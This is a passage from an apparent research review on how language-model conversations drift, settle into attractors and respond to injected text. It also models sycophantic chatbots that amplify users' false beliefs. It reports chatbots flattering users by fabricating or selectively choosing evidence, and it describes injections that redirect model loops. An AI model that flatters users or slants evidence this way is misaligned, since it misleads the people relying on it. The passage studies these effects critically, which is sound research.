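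The fit for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders is unstable. Its slope of −2.444 means that φ is −1.444, so each departure from equilibrium would switch sides and grow by 44% per turn. A departure of 1 unit would become 13 units after seven turns. Nothing in the paper suggests that the divergence really did this. It more likely dropped at the two reminders and rebounded afterwards, which a regression without a term for reminders would fit as overshooting. Because a conversation that followed the fitted rule would move away from 17.6 instead of settling there, the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is at best a change in the average.

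For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the fitted equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes reminders as consistently lowering it. There are too few data points for either the rise or the reported decreases to mean much.

### A bound that turns negative

*Drift No More?* also gives a limit on how far the divergence can be from its equilibrium, D*:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

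Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a departure that remains after each turn, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term shrinks towards zero as the conversation goes on. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative, so the upper bound on the distance eventually becomes negative, although a distance cannot be negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the bound approaches −2. This problem arises with strong reminders, the same case in which the equilibrium shifts downward according to the paper.

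The formula treats a reminder as something that brings the divergence closer to the old equilibrium. But a reminder pushes the divergence down even when it is already below that level, so it moves the equilibrium itself. If reminders subtract δ at every turn and g is a straight line, the new equilibrium is D′ = D* − δ/(1 − λ), and the correct bound is:

|D(t) − D′| ≤ λ^t·|D(0) − D′| + ε/(1 − λ)

With the same numbers, reminders lower the equilibrium by 4 but do not narrow the band of noise around it, so the divergence ends up within 2 of the new level.

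In the experiments, the researchers gave only two reminders per conversation. Under the same rule, the effect of one reminder on successive turns is δ, λδ, then λ²δ. If λ is close to zero, as slopes near −1 imply, a reminder helps for only about one turn. The corrected bound also assumes that λ is below 1, so it presupposes a restoring force and can't be evidence for one.

The results support the weaker claim that divergence from GPT-4.1 did not grow uncontrollably within these few turns, even as the user's requests increasingly conflicted with the original rules. In the customer-service task, reminders brought the models somewhat closer to GPT-4.1 on average.

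### Tasks with a right answer

Two models can stay equally far apart while both get worse. Detecting this requires tasks with answers that a program can check. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

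In one example, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long this will take. The melting rate comes last in the problem, so a model that answers before reading it will give three hours and then have to revise this to five.

Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models and found that performance was on average 39% lower when the model received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when it received the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. The models could often still do the tasks, but their performance became erratic. Across ten runs of each conversation, the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles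 more than doubled.

*Drift No More?* uses GPT-4.1 as its reference and tests other models against it, including LLaMA-3.1-8B. In multi-message conversations, GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% of its single-message performance and LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 62.5%. These results show that GPT-4.1 is a poor fixed reference for measuring how conversations go wrong, although they don't show that both models drifted in the rewriting experiment, because the tasks are different.

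Laban and colleagues tested whether the loss keeps growing with the number of turns by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it was 32, 45 and 56. Much of the increase came with the first split. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that they had used only complicated instructions, so even the halves were hard, which may explain why the decline was not steeper afterwards. A loss that appears early and then levels off could be called an equilibrium, although it does not involve a return to a set level.

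The results of restating the instructions support the same conclusion. When the user repeated all earlier pieces at every turn, GPT-4o recovered 18% of the loss and GPT-4o-mini recovered 31%. In another variant, the user waited until the end, told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, and restated everything in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the recap and 90.9 when it received the same list of pieces with no conversation before it. So even with the full instructions in the latest message, something in the earlier conversation still lowered the score.

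The model's own earlier replies are part of the cause. Laban and colleagues found that models attempt complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those answers. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested this more directly with models that answer questions about videos. Deleting the model's earlier replies from the transcript raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, while wrong earlier replies pushed later answers toward error. This is a mechanism for positive feedback, in which an error makes further errors more likely.

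A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its words. At the lowest temperature, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs fell from 18 points to 3 when it received everything at once, but stayed at around 30 points in conversation. Laban and colleagues attribute the gap in conversation to small early differences that cascade through later turns. A strong restoring force would make such differences fade.

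*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, that the model's interpretation gradually moves away from what the user means. It reports a substantial recovery when a separate "mediator" component rewrites the user's input to clarify the intention. The two explanations are compatible, since a wrong early answer can also leave a wrong interpretation in the transcript, and under both the model doesn't recover without help.

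### Newer models and longer conversations

Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 with newer models and still found a loss of accuracy, though it had fallen from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, let ten models search for documents before each answer. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the question came in pieces, and the variation between runs rose by 47%. Some of the drop in quality came from the search, which worked less well with the reworded question. For some search methods, repeating the earlier turns nearly closed the gap.

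*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with a simulated user who corrected earlier details and switched between related tasks, as well as revealing information gradually. On school maths, GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped from 99% to 80.5% after six such changes. Gradual revealing alone lowered accuracy by only 3 points, while two changes of task lowered it by 11.5. So on easy problems, a recent model may handle missing information well but still confuse an old task with a new one. In conversations with task changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries rose from 65% to 75% when the user restated the complete current request at every turn, compared with 80% when it got a single message.

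These studies mostly score an answer to a task that the user has changed or completed along the way, rather than compliance with one fixed instruction over time. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured such compliance over 50 turns, with instructions such as avoiding pronouns or writing every reply in a snarky tone. Another language model judged each reply. With a single instruction given in the first turn, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. If that decline was roughly even, accuracy would have fallen by less than 4% by turn 8, and an experiment as short and noisy as the rewriting task could easily have missed it.

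The decline in *SEQUOR* might still be a slow approach to some lower equilibrium. But in a variant where the user replaced the instruction every ten turns, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41, and then fell faster than it had after turn 1. The models could still follow instructions late in a long conversation, but they followed recent instructions better than old ones, and the user's new message restored their accuracy.

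Drift can also persist once it occurs. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight turns in which the user kept adding requirements to a program. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. In the rewriting task, by contrast, a high divergence at one turn had no clear effect on the next. One reason may be that faults in a program remain in the code at the next turn, while a model that rewrites a paragraph starts afresh each time. If so, φ is close to 0 for some tasks and close to 1 for others, and whether drift settles at a fixed level depends on the task.

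### An experiment that could show a restoring force

The rewriting task would suit this test, because a program can count words and bullet points without comparing the replies with another model's. An experimenter could let a model follow the rules for several turns, then copy the transcript a few hundred times. The experimenter would replace the model's last reply with a chatty one of 240 words in half the copies and a formal one of 150 words in the other half. All the conversations would then continue for at least 20 turns with the same neutral requests, such as new passages to rewrite, and without reminders. The software would keep the full history so that the planted reply stayed in the transcript.

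The test would track the average gap in word count between the two halves. Both halves face the same requests, so changes in the requests can't create or close a gap. If the gap goes from 90 words to 45 and then to about 22, φ is 0.5 and the planted reply's influence fades. If the gap stays at 90, there is no restoring force, and if it grows, the model is amplifying its own departure. Repeating the test with planted replies of different lengths, including some too short, would show whether the restoring force grows with the size of the gap. With a standard deviation of 20 words and 100 conversations in each half, the standard error of the gap would be about 3 words.

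If the gap vanishes after one turn, the model may have corrected itself completely, or the planted reply may never have affected it. A regression slope of −1 has the same ambiguity. A second pair of conversations, with the length rule deleted from the transcript, could distinguish the two explanations. If long replies persist only when the rule is absent, the rule is causing the correction.

To test for a set point, the experimenter would change the rule to 250–300 words in another set of copies and check whether replies converge on the new range from both above and below. This test would not show whether the model compares its earlier replies with the rule or follows the rule afresh each time. Hiding the earlier replies from the model would help distinguish these possibilities. If its replies return to the range just as quickly, the model is not relying on that comparison.

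## Where models talking to themselves or each other end up

A user's new requests keep changing the direction of a conversation. Without a human, its course depends only on the opening text, the models, the software around them and chance, so it is easier to see where the process leads by itself. In the simplest case, a model works on its own last output.

### Paraphrasing in circles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round the model saw only its previous paraphrase. The models tended to alternate between two versions rather than move ever further from the original wording. In GPT-4o-mini's seventh paraphrase of a sentence about the US Senate, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard". In the eighth it "acts as a protection", and the ninth uses "safeguard" again.

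The researchers measured this with edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased whole paragraphs, each version differed from the one two rounds earlier by 0.20 on average. A direct paraphrase differs from its source by 0.68.

The wording alternates between two versions because the task rules out returning the same text, while the previous version is always a valid paraphrase of the current one. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and required a text different from both, the cycle lengthened to three. The cycle's length therefore depends on what the software shows the model, as well as on the model itself.

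The cycle persisted under random switching between four prompts and under alternation between four different models. It was regular partly because the model wrote ten candidates per round and the software kept the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

Wang and colleagues also disturbed the loop by altering 5% of the text after every round. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, swapping in synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while shuffling words lowered it to 0.62. Because the edits never stopped, these results show that the cycle tolerates constant interference, but not whether a text returns to its old cycle after a single disturbance.

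### Whether another round of correction helps

Developers often ask a model to check and revise its own answer. In April 2026, Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, described this as a loop in which one model is both the controller and the plant, the engineers' word for the thing that a controller corrects. Each answer is either correct or incorrect. In each round, a share of the incorrect answers becomes correct (the error-correction rate, ECR) and a share of the correct ones becomes incorrect (the error-introduction rate, EIR). If Acc is the current accuracy, the accuracy after another round is:

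Acc·(1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc)·ECR

The round helps if it fixes more answers than it breaks, so that (1 − Acc)·ECR > Acc·EIR. Dividing both sides by EIR and by 1 − Acc gives Liu and Meng's threshold:

ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc)

At 80% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Out of 100 answers, 80 are correct and 20 are not, so the model has four times as many chances to break an answer as to fix one. If it breaks 5% of the correct answers and fixes 15% of the incorrect ones, it loses 4 and gains 3, and accuracy falls to 79%. Fixing 25% would raise it to 81%. At 95% accuracy, the fix rate would have to be more than 19 times the break rate for accuracy to rise.

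Accuracy is stable on both sides of what Liu and Meng call a stability threshold. Their equation can be rewritten as ECR + (1 − ECR − EIR)·Acc, which is the one-variable rule with c = ECR and φ = 1 − ECR − EIR. Its equilibrium is ECR/(ECR + EIR). If ECR is 15% and EIR is 5%, φ is 0.8 and accuracy settles at 75%, whether it starts at 80% or 60%. The threshold separates cases where the equilibrium is above the current accuracy from cases where it is below.

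Across seven models and three sets of reasoning questions, self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 and several others became less accurate. The models that held steady or improved all had an EIR (the rate at which self-correction makes right answers wrong) below 0.5%. GPT-4o-mini had an EIR of 2% and lost 6.2 points. Prompting it to verify its answer before changing anything brought its EIR to zero and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points. The small gain shows that the model still fixed very few wrong answers.

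The equilibrium also depends on both rates staying constant from round to round, which is doubtful. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became worse at recognising correct answers the longer those answers stayed in the correction loop, possibly because the answers that a model easily recognises as correct leave first. For the answers that remain, EIR would then rise with each round and the equilibrium would fall. *CyberCorrect* (2026) proposes tracking such dynamics directly by counting how often corrections overshoot or oscillate.

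### Pushing a loop with injected text

Kaplanski tested how a settled loop responds to a single disturbance. In his main experiment, gpt-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, and the software added each output to the end of the transcript. At step 15, he injected 20 to 400 tokens from late in another run of the same loop, so the added text read like a plausible continuation. At each step, he converted the last 4,000 characters of the transcript into a list of numbers representing their content, and he sorted these lists into 12 clusters. He did 200 runs for each amount of injected text and paired each run with an undisturbed one that had the same opening.

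The twins are essential because 35% of undisturbed pairs end in different clusters by chance, a rate that Kaplanski calls the stochastic floor. The transcript in these runs kept only its latest 12,000 characters:

| Injected tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the twin | Points above the floor | Moved at injection and stayed in that new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 7 | 4% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 | 7% |
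| 80 | 58% | 23 | 4% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 | 16% |

By interpolation, about 40 tokens, or two sentences, are enough for half the runs to end somewhere different from their twins, though the floor accounts for most of that half. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens. Content also mattered. In a smaller pilot, off-topic paragraphs changed the ending in only 22–26% of runs at any dose from 20 to 400 tokens, no more than chance would.

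The last column shows how rarely a run moved to a new cluster and stayed there. The escape rates in the first section, such as 75–80% with the full history and 1,500 tokens, are looser because they count any run that moved at injection and ended outside its original cluster. The 16% and 75–80% figures therefore differ in dose and definition as well as memory.

At 400 tokens, the published escape rates on the looser measure are 36% with the short memory and 53% with the full history, but the 36% is too high. The injection moved only 69 of the 200 short-memory runs (34.5%) to another cluster, so no more than that could have escaped. Of these 69, 13 returned to the original cluster, 32 stayed in the new one and 24 went elsewhere, so 56 runs escaped, or 28%. With the full history, the same dose moved 68% of runs at the moment of injection. Memory can't explain this difference, because the transcript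 was then only about 10,000 characters long and the short-memory limit had not yet removed anything. A likelier cause is that Kaplanski computed the clusters separately for the two experiments and the boundaries fell in different places.

Looking only at the runs that moved is more informative. At a dose of 400 tokens, 19% of them ended back in their original cluster with the short memory, and Kaplanski's figures imply 22% with the full history. The implied share with the full history is between 16% and 24% at every dose from 200 to 3,000 tokens. These figures show no benefit at 400 tokens from deleting the injected text, though deletion should help a run recover. Kaplanski did not run the short memory at higher doses, where it might matter more.

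### How the software updates the context

The clearest evidence that the update rule matters comes from another of Kaplanski's experiments. In some loops the software added each output to the transcript, while in others it threw the old text away and kept only the latest output, as Wang and colleagues did. He then delivered the same injections in two ways. In one, the injected text took the place of the model's output at step 15. In the other, the model read the injected text once while writing step 15, and only its own output went forward:

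| Loop | Tokens | Injected text takes the place of the output | Model only reads the injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, keep the transcript | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, keep only the latest output | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, keep only the latest output | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| | 200 | 92% | 12% |

The percentages are the shares of runs that ended in a different cluster from their twins, with 50 runs in each condition. The paraphrasing loop looks extremely fragile in the third column and fairly robust in the fourth, although the model and the injected text are the same. In the third column, the injected text becomes the model's entire next input, so the loop has nothing of the earlier run to return to. The 98% is therefore very weak evidence of how easily the model changes course. In a loop that keeps its transcript,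 a 400-token injection is only about 13% of a 12,000-character input, and the rest of the input also affects what the model writes next.

Stability is therefore a property of the model together with its update rule. This matters for software that periodically replaces a long conversation with a summary. If an injected sentence gets into the summary, it remains while most of the conversation that might have counteracted it disappears.

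Kaplanski also ran dialogues in which gpt-4o-mini played both a curious user and a helpful assistant. Twenty tokens of off-topic text changed the ending in 70% of these runs, and 400 tokens changed it in 58%. Because the effect didn't grow with the amount of text, it may be mostly ordinary divergence between runs. The floor of 35% comes from the continuation loop, so it can't be subtracted here. The dialogues were also harder to predict than the continuation loop. Given the state at step 10, a classifier tested on new kinds of topic identified the final cluster 34% of the time, compared with 73% for the loop.

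### The spiritual bliss pattern

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) says that more than 90% of these conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary.

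*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for the pattern in seven newer or smaller models. Two copies of each model held five dialogues of 60 messages, each starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that gave them no task and left them free to explore. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned overlapping stretches of 14 messages to one of six phases, the last two of which count as bliss.

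Four of the seven models reached those phases before the dialogue was half over and stayed there: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly did not. So models from other companies also show the pattern, and not all of Anthropic's do. The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only with questionnaires and safety tests, so it doesn't show whether the most capable models in its sample still drift this way.

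The long stay in the final phases is better evidence of a stable state than a single last message would be. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also argue that models reach this region from different starting points, which would suggest a basin. But every dialogue used the same greeting and open-ended prompt, so only the models differed. Mapping a basin would require starting one model from many different openings, including dull or hostile ones.

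When the researchers placed a finished dialogue ahead of harmful requests, most models with room to improve gave safe responses more often, and the gain was larger after dialogues that ended in bliss. However, the blissful dialogues came mostly from different models than the others. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a dialogue about arithmetic also made attacks less successful, so the spiritual content may have little to do with the improvement.

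### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms, for 20 turns each, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In self-play, the same model argued both sides. They converted each message into 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected style and approach more than subject matter. Each model's self-play debates tended to end in that model's own region of this 384-dimensional space.

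Ko and Geiping's main evidence is a separation score, which is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final messages around their centre. The scores range from 1.5 to 4.1, and they interpret any score above 1 as separation. But the score can't be below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the first group's spread plus the second group's average squared distance from the first group's centre. Dividing by the first group's spread gives 1 plus a term that is never negative.

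The score can be misleading. Suppose two models each have final messages at −1 and 1 on a line. The spread of each is 1, and the squared distances between one model's messages and the other's are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is 2 even though both models end at the same points.

Gemini Flash scores well above the others by this standard, at 4.08. Qwen 3.5, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini score between 2.05 and 2.39. Claude Opus, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron score below 2, which means that Gemini Flash's final messages are on average closer to the centre of each of these models' endings than that model's own final messages are. Another test finds that endings cluster by model more than they would by chance, but only weakly, at 0.07 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups.

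The endings did not generally converge either. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for five. This comparison is imperfect because the first turn seems to be the scripted opening, as six of the eight models have exactly the same spread there. If so, we would also expect the models to start in a shared region and then separate, since each moves from a common script to its own way of writing.

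Debates between different models show more clearly that the speakers affect each other. On average, the two models' final messages were 24% closer together than in their separate self-play debates. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, and about zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation itself, which Haiku already did often in self-play.

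Ko and Geiping then measured how far each model moved from its self-play ending towards its partner's. A pull of 0 means the model didn't move, and 1 means it reached its partner's ending. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67, although nano's figure comes from a single partner.

Some of this pull would appear even without any influence, for the same reason that an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one. A model's self-play ending varies from run to run. If it happens to lie far from the partner's, a fresh run will probably end closer, and the measure counts this as pull. Suppose that both models' endings on a topic vary with variance V and that their average endings are a distance D apart. We calculate that the expected pull without any influence is roughly:

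V / (D² + 2V)

If D² is twice V, this is 0.25, almost the same as Claude Haiku's score. The formula also makes a model whose endings vary less look dominant over one whose endings vary more. Ko and Geiping could correct for both effects by computing the pull for a second self-play run and subtracting it. The reduction in distance between the models doesn't have this bias, so some influence is real, but which model pulls harder is less certain.

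### What would show an attractor

An attractor is a pattern that a system returns to after a small disturbance. If a model's conversations end in the same region after 20 turns, that is weaker evidence of an attractor than such a return, because models have recognisable styles from their first reply. Different models' twentieth replies would fall into different regions even without attractors.

Neither Ko and Geiping nor Lopez-Sola and colleagues briefly disturbed a conversation to see whether it would return to its earlier state. A debate with a different model is a kind of disturbance, but it lasted until the end, as did Wang and colleagues' edits. Kaplanski's single injection comes closest to this test. In his continuation loops, only about a fifth of the runs that moved went back to their original cluster. If the 12 clusters were equally common, a run that wandered at random would be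 in its original one about 8% of the time. There may be some pull toward the original cluster, then, but it is too weak to bring most displaced runs back. When he extended the full-history runs with large injections from 30 steps to 80, about half were still in, or had returned to, the cluster that the injection had moved them to.

Ko and Geiping's debates could provide a better test if the software replaced Claude Haiku with a second copy of Nemotron after 20 turns. If the messages then move to the region where Nemotron's self-play usually ends, that region attracts them from at least one other place. For the bliss pattern, an experimenter could wait until two copies of a model are exchanging blessings, replace one message with a question about filing taxes, and compare the continuation with undisturbed copies of the same dialogue. The conversation might return to blessings just because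 the models imitate the many already in the transcript. Repeating the test with the earlier messages deleted would show how much of the return depends on them.

### Whether small biases are amplified

The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that the bliss pattern comes from what Ko and Geiping describe as the recursive amplification of small biases. A model's reply is slightly warmer or more spiritual than its partner's last message, the partner responds in kind, and the difference compounds. This is Bateson's symmetrical escalation. Two copies of one model have the same inertia r and the same slope s, so under the stability condition for couples, warmth escalates if s is greater than 1 − r.

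However, a small bias can change a conversation a lot without being amplified. In the one-variable rule, suppose that each turn adds 1 point of warmth and that 95% of the existing warmth carries over. Starting from zero, warmth rises to 4.5 after five turns and 15.7 after 30, and levels off at 20. If 105% carries over, it reaches 5.5 after five turns and 66 after 30. Only the second case is escalation, because an extra point of warmth grows over later turns. In the first case, an extra point fades, and the conversation becomes warm because the same small push recurs at every turn. The two cases are hard to distinguish early on, and later the scale's maximum may hide the difference.

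In the debates, models picked up habits such as flattery from their partners, so the slope for some traits is probably above zero, though not necessarily above 1 − r. But when two copies discussed a topic without assigned sides, their agreement with the statement, on a scale from 1 to 5, settled at a level typical of the model instead of becoming ever more extreme. Any amplification must therefore be specific to certain traits.

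A model without a user may also gradually leave the assistant character it was trained to play. Researchers have traced such drift along an internal direction called the Assistant Axis, and it could happen alongside amplification.

The planted-reply test from the previous section would also measure amplification. An experimenter could make one message early in a dialogue slightly more grateful and check whether the difference from unaltered copies of the dialogue grows over later turns. Pairing a model that reaches bliss, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one that usually doesn't, such as Grok 4.3, would also test this. If Grok responds only weakly to warmth, the product of the two models' slopes should fall, and the pair should be less likely to escalate.

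## A model of runaway belief between a flattering chatbot and a rational user

A chatbot and a person may amplify each other's false beliefs. This is a more serious worry than warmth between two copies of a model, which does little harm by itself. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The paper starts from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate them, which arises partly because human raters reward agreeable answers during training. When a chatbot confirms a user's suspicion, she treats the reply as independent support. She then states the suspicion more firmly, which shapes the next reply.

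The researchers tested this in 300 ten-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides. The simulated user opened by saying that her team had not invited her to lunch and asking whether they meant to exclude her. The researchers varied her paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The rating of the chatbot's message predicted that of the user's next message with a coefficient of 0.37, and the rating of the user's message predicted that of the chatbot's with a coefficient of 0.45.

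This does not yet show escalation. The product of the coefficients is 0.17. If we treat them as the slopes in the couples model and assume equal inertia on both sides, paranoia would escalate only if that inertia exceeded about 0.59. The paper does not report the inertias. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a user reveals little about human thinking.

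### A rational user and a bot that agrees

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite almost 300 documented cases of users who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long chats with a chatbot. To find out whether this could happen to someone who makes no errors of reasoning, they built a model in which the user updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

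The question has two possible answers, for example that a vaccine is safe (true) or dangerous (false). The user starts at 50%. Each round consists of her message and the bot's reply:

1. She voices an opinion drawn at random from her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately sees two pieces of news. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
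3. With probability π, the bot flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make this up. Otherwise it picks one of the two items at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the bot always reports impartially.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If p is her confidence in the falsehood, the log-odds are x = ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. A report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe (3/5 against 2/5), so it adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to x. A reassuring report subtracts the same amount.

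Suppose she first says she is worried and the bot confirms it. Her confidence in the danger rises to 60%, and she now has a 60% chance of voicing the worry again. A second confirmation raises her confidence to 69%, and a third to 77%. If she voices the opposite opinion and the bot agrees, her confidence falls back one step. After a net eleven messages in favour of the falsehood, her confidence is 98.9%, and a twelfth raises it to 99.2%.

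The loop is in how her belief affects the evidence that she receives. The chance that the next message supports the falsehood is:

π·p + (1 − π)·0.4

The more she believes the falsehood, the more support for it she hears. The impartial reports work in the other direction, because 60% of them support the truth. The two effects cancel out when this chance is one half, which gives a tipping point at:

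p* = 0.4 + 0.1/π

With π = 0.5, the tipping point is 60%. Below it she drifts towards the truth on average, and above it towards the falsehood. With π = 0.8, the tipping point is 52.5%. If π is less than 1/6, the formula gives a value above 100%, so there is no tipping point. Even a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood would then slowly recover if she kept talking. We derived the tipping point ourselves from the model's rules.

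### The simulations and the random-error control

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, and counted the conversations in which the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. This was very rare with an impartial bot. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1 and rose to one half at π = 1. At that value, the user no longer receives real news and is equally likely to become certain of either answer.

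The count includes anyone who ever reaches 99%, so it combines temporary and sustained false certainty. When π is below 1/6, a run of misleading messages can cause false certainty, but it doesn't last, whereas above 1/6 the feedback loop sustains it.

False reports could mislead the user even without flattery, so the study also tests a bot that errs at random. With probability π, this bot makes a random claim regardless of what the user has said, so it still makes errors, but the user's belief doesn't influence its next message. At every π above zero, the flattering bot produced false certainty significantly more often than the random one.

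We calculated from these rules that at π = 0.5, about 31% of users reach false certainty with the flattering bot and about 5% with the random one. At π = 1, the figures are 50% and 23%. The random bot's messages are then no more informative than coin tosses, and 100 tosses quite often produce a surplus of twelve. Later tosses can undo that surplus, whereas a flattering bot keeps confirming what the user now believes.

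### Selected truths

One proposed remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up. In the next version of the model, the bot can report only true items, but when it flatters, it still chooses the one that best fits the user's opinion. This restriction lowered the rate of false certainty, but the effect remained significant even at π = 0.1.

With two pieces of news, at least one supports the falsehood 64% of the time, so a bot that always flatters can confirm her worry in most rounds without lying. We calculate that the tipping point at π = 1 rises from 50% to 71%, and the share of users who reach false certainty falls from 50% to about 15%. A tipping point now exists only if π is above 0.42. Limiting the bot to true statements weakens the loop considerably, but the user is still misled because she assumes that the bot chose its facts impartially.

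An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) supports this part of the argument. In it, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind it over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both rules, so it doesn't help them find their mistake.

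With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even numbers. Average confidence rose by 5 points with the unmodified model and fell by 57 points with random sequences. The task is artificial, and three rounds are too few to show a runaway loop, but the results show that real people can fail to account for how a chatbot selects its examples.

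The theoretical analysis also has a less alarming implication. In it, the chatbot draws examples at random from those the user's hypothesis would produce, instead of always choosing the most favourable one. This makes individuals more certain but leaves the average belief across many users unchanged. If there are only two hypotheses, a group that starts 70% sure of the truth eventually splits into 70% who are certain of the truth and 30% who are certain of the falsehood.

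### Warning the user

The other remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how the bot flatters but not the rate, π, at which it does so. She treats every value of π as equally likely at first, then estimates it from the conversation while also judging the vaccine. False certainty became much rarer. It was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less common from 0.6 upwards, because constant agreement is easy to detect. A bot that selected true facts misled this user more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

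If the vaccine is safe, such a user's risk of ever becoming 99% sure that it is dangerous is at most about 1%, however long she talks. This is an average over all the levels of flattery that she considers possible, and the risk can be higher at a particular level. The limit holds because any transcript that makes her 99% sure of danger must be at least 99 times as probable if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe. The total probability of these transcripts cannot exceed 1 if the vaccine is dangerous, so it is at most 1/99 if the vaccine is safe. The large effects in the paper come from a user who reasons perfectly from a wrong assumption about the bot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots.

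Real people are unlikely to do this well after a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot over eight exchanges. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced their trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.18 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how right they thought they had been or on their willingness to make amends.

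This result does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest, and the 95% interval for how right people felt includes reductions of up to 0.19. The study also measured people's views of their own conduct, which may respond differently from beliefs about the world. Still, a banner gives people much less information than the ideal user has, who is protected by knowing the bot's exact strategy and correcting for it after every message.

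### Flattery as gain

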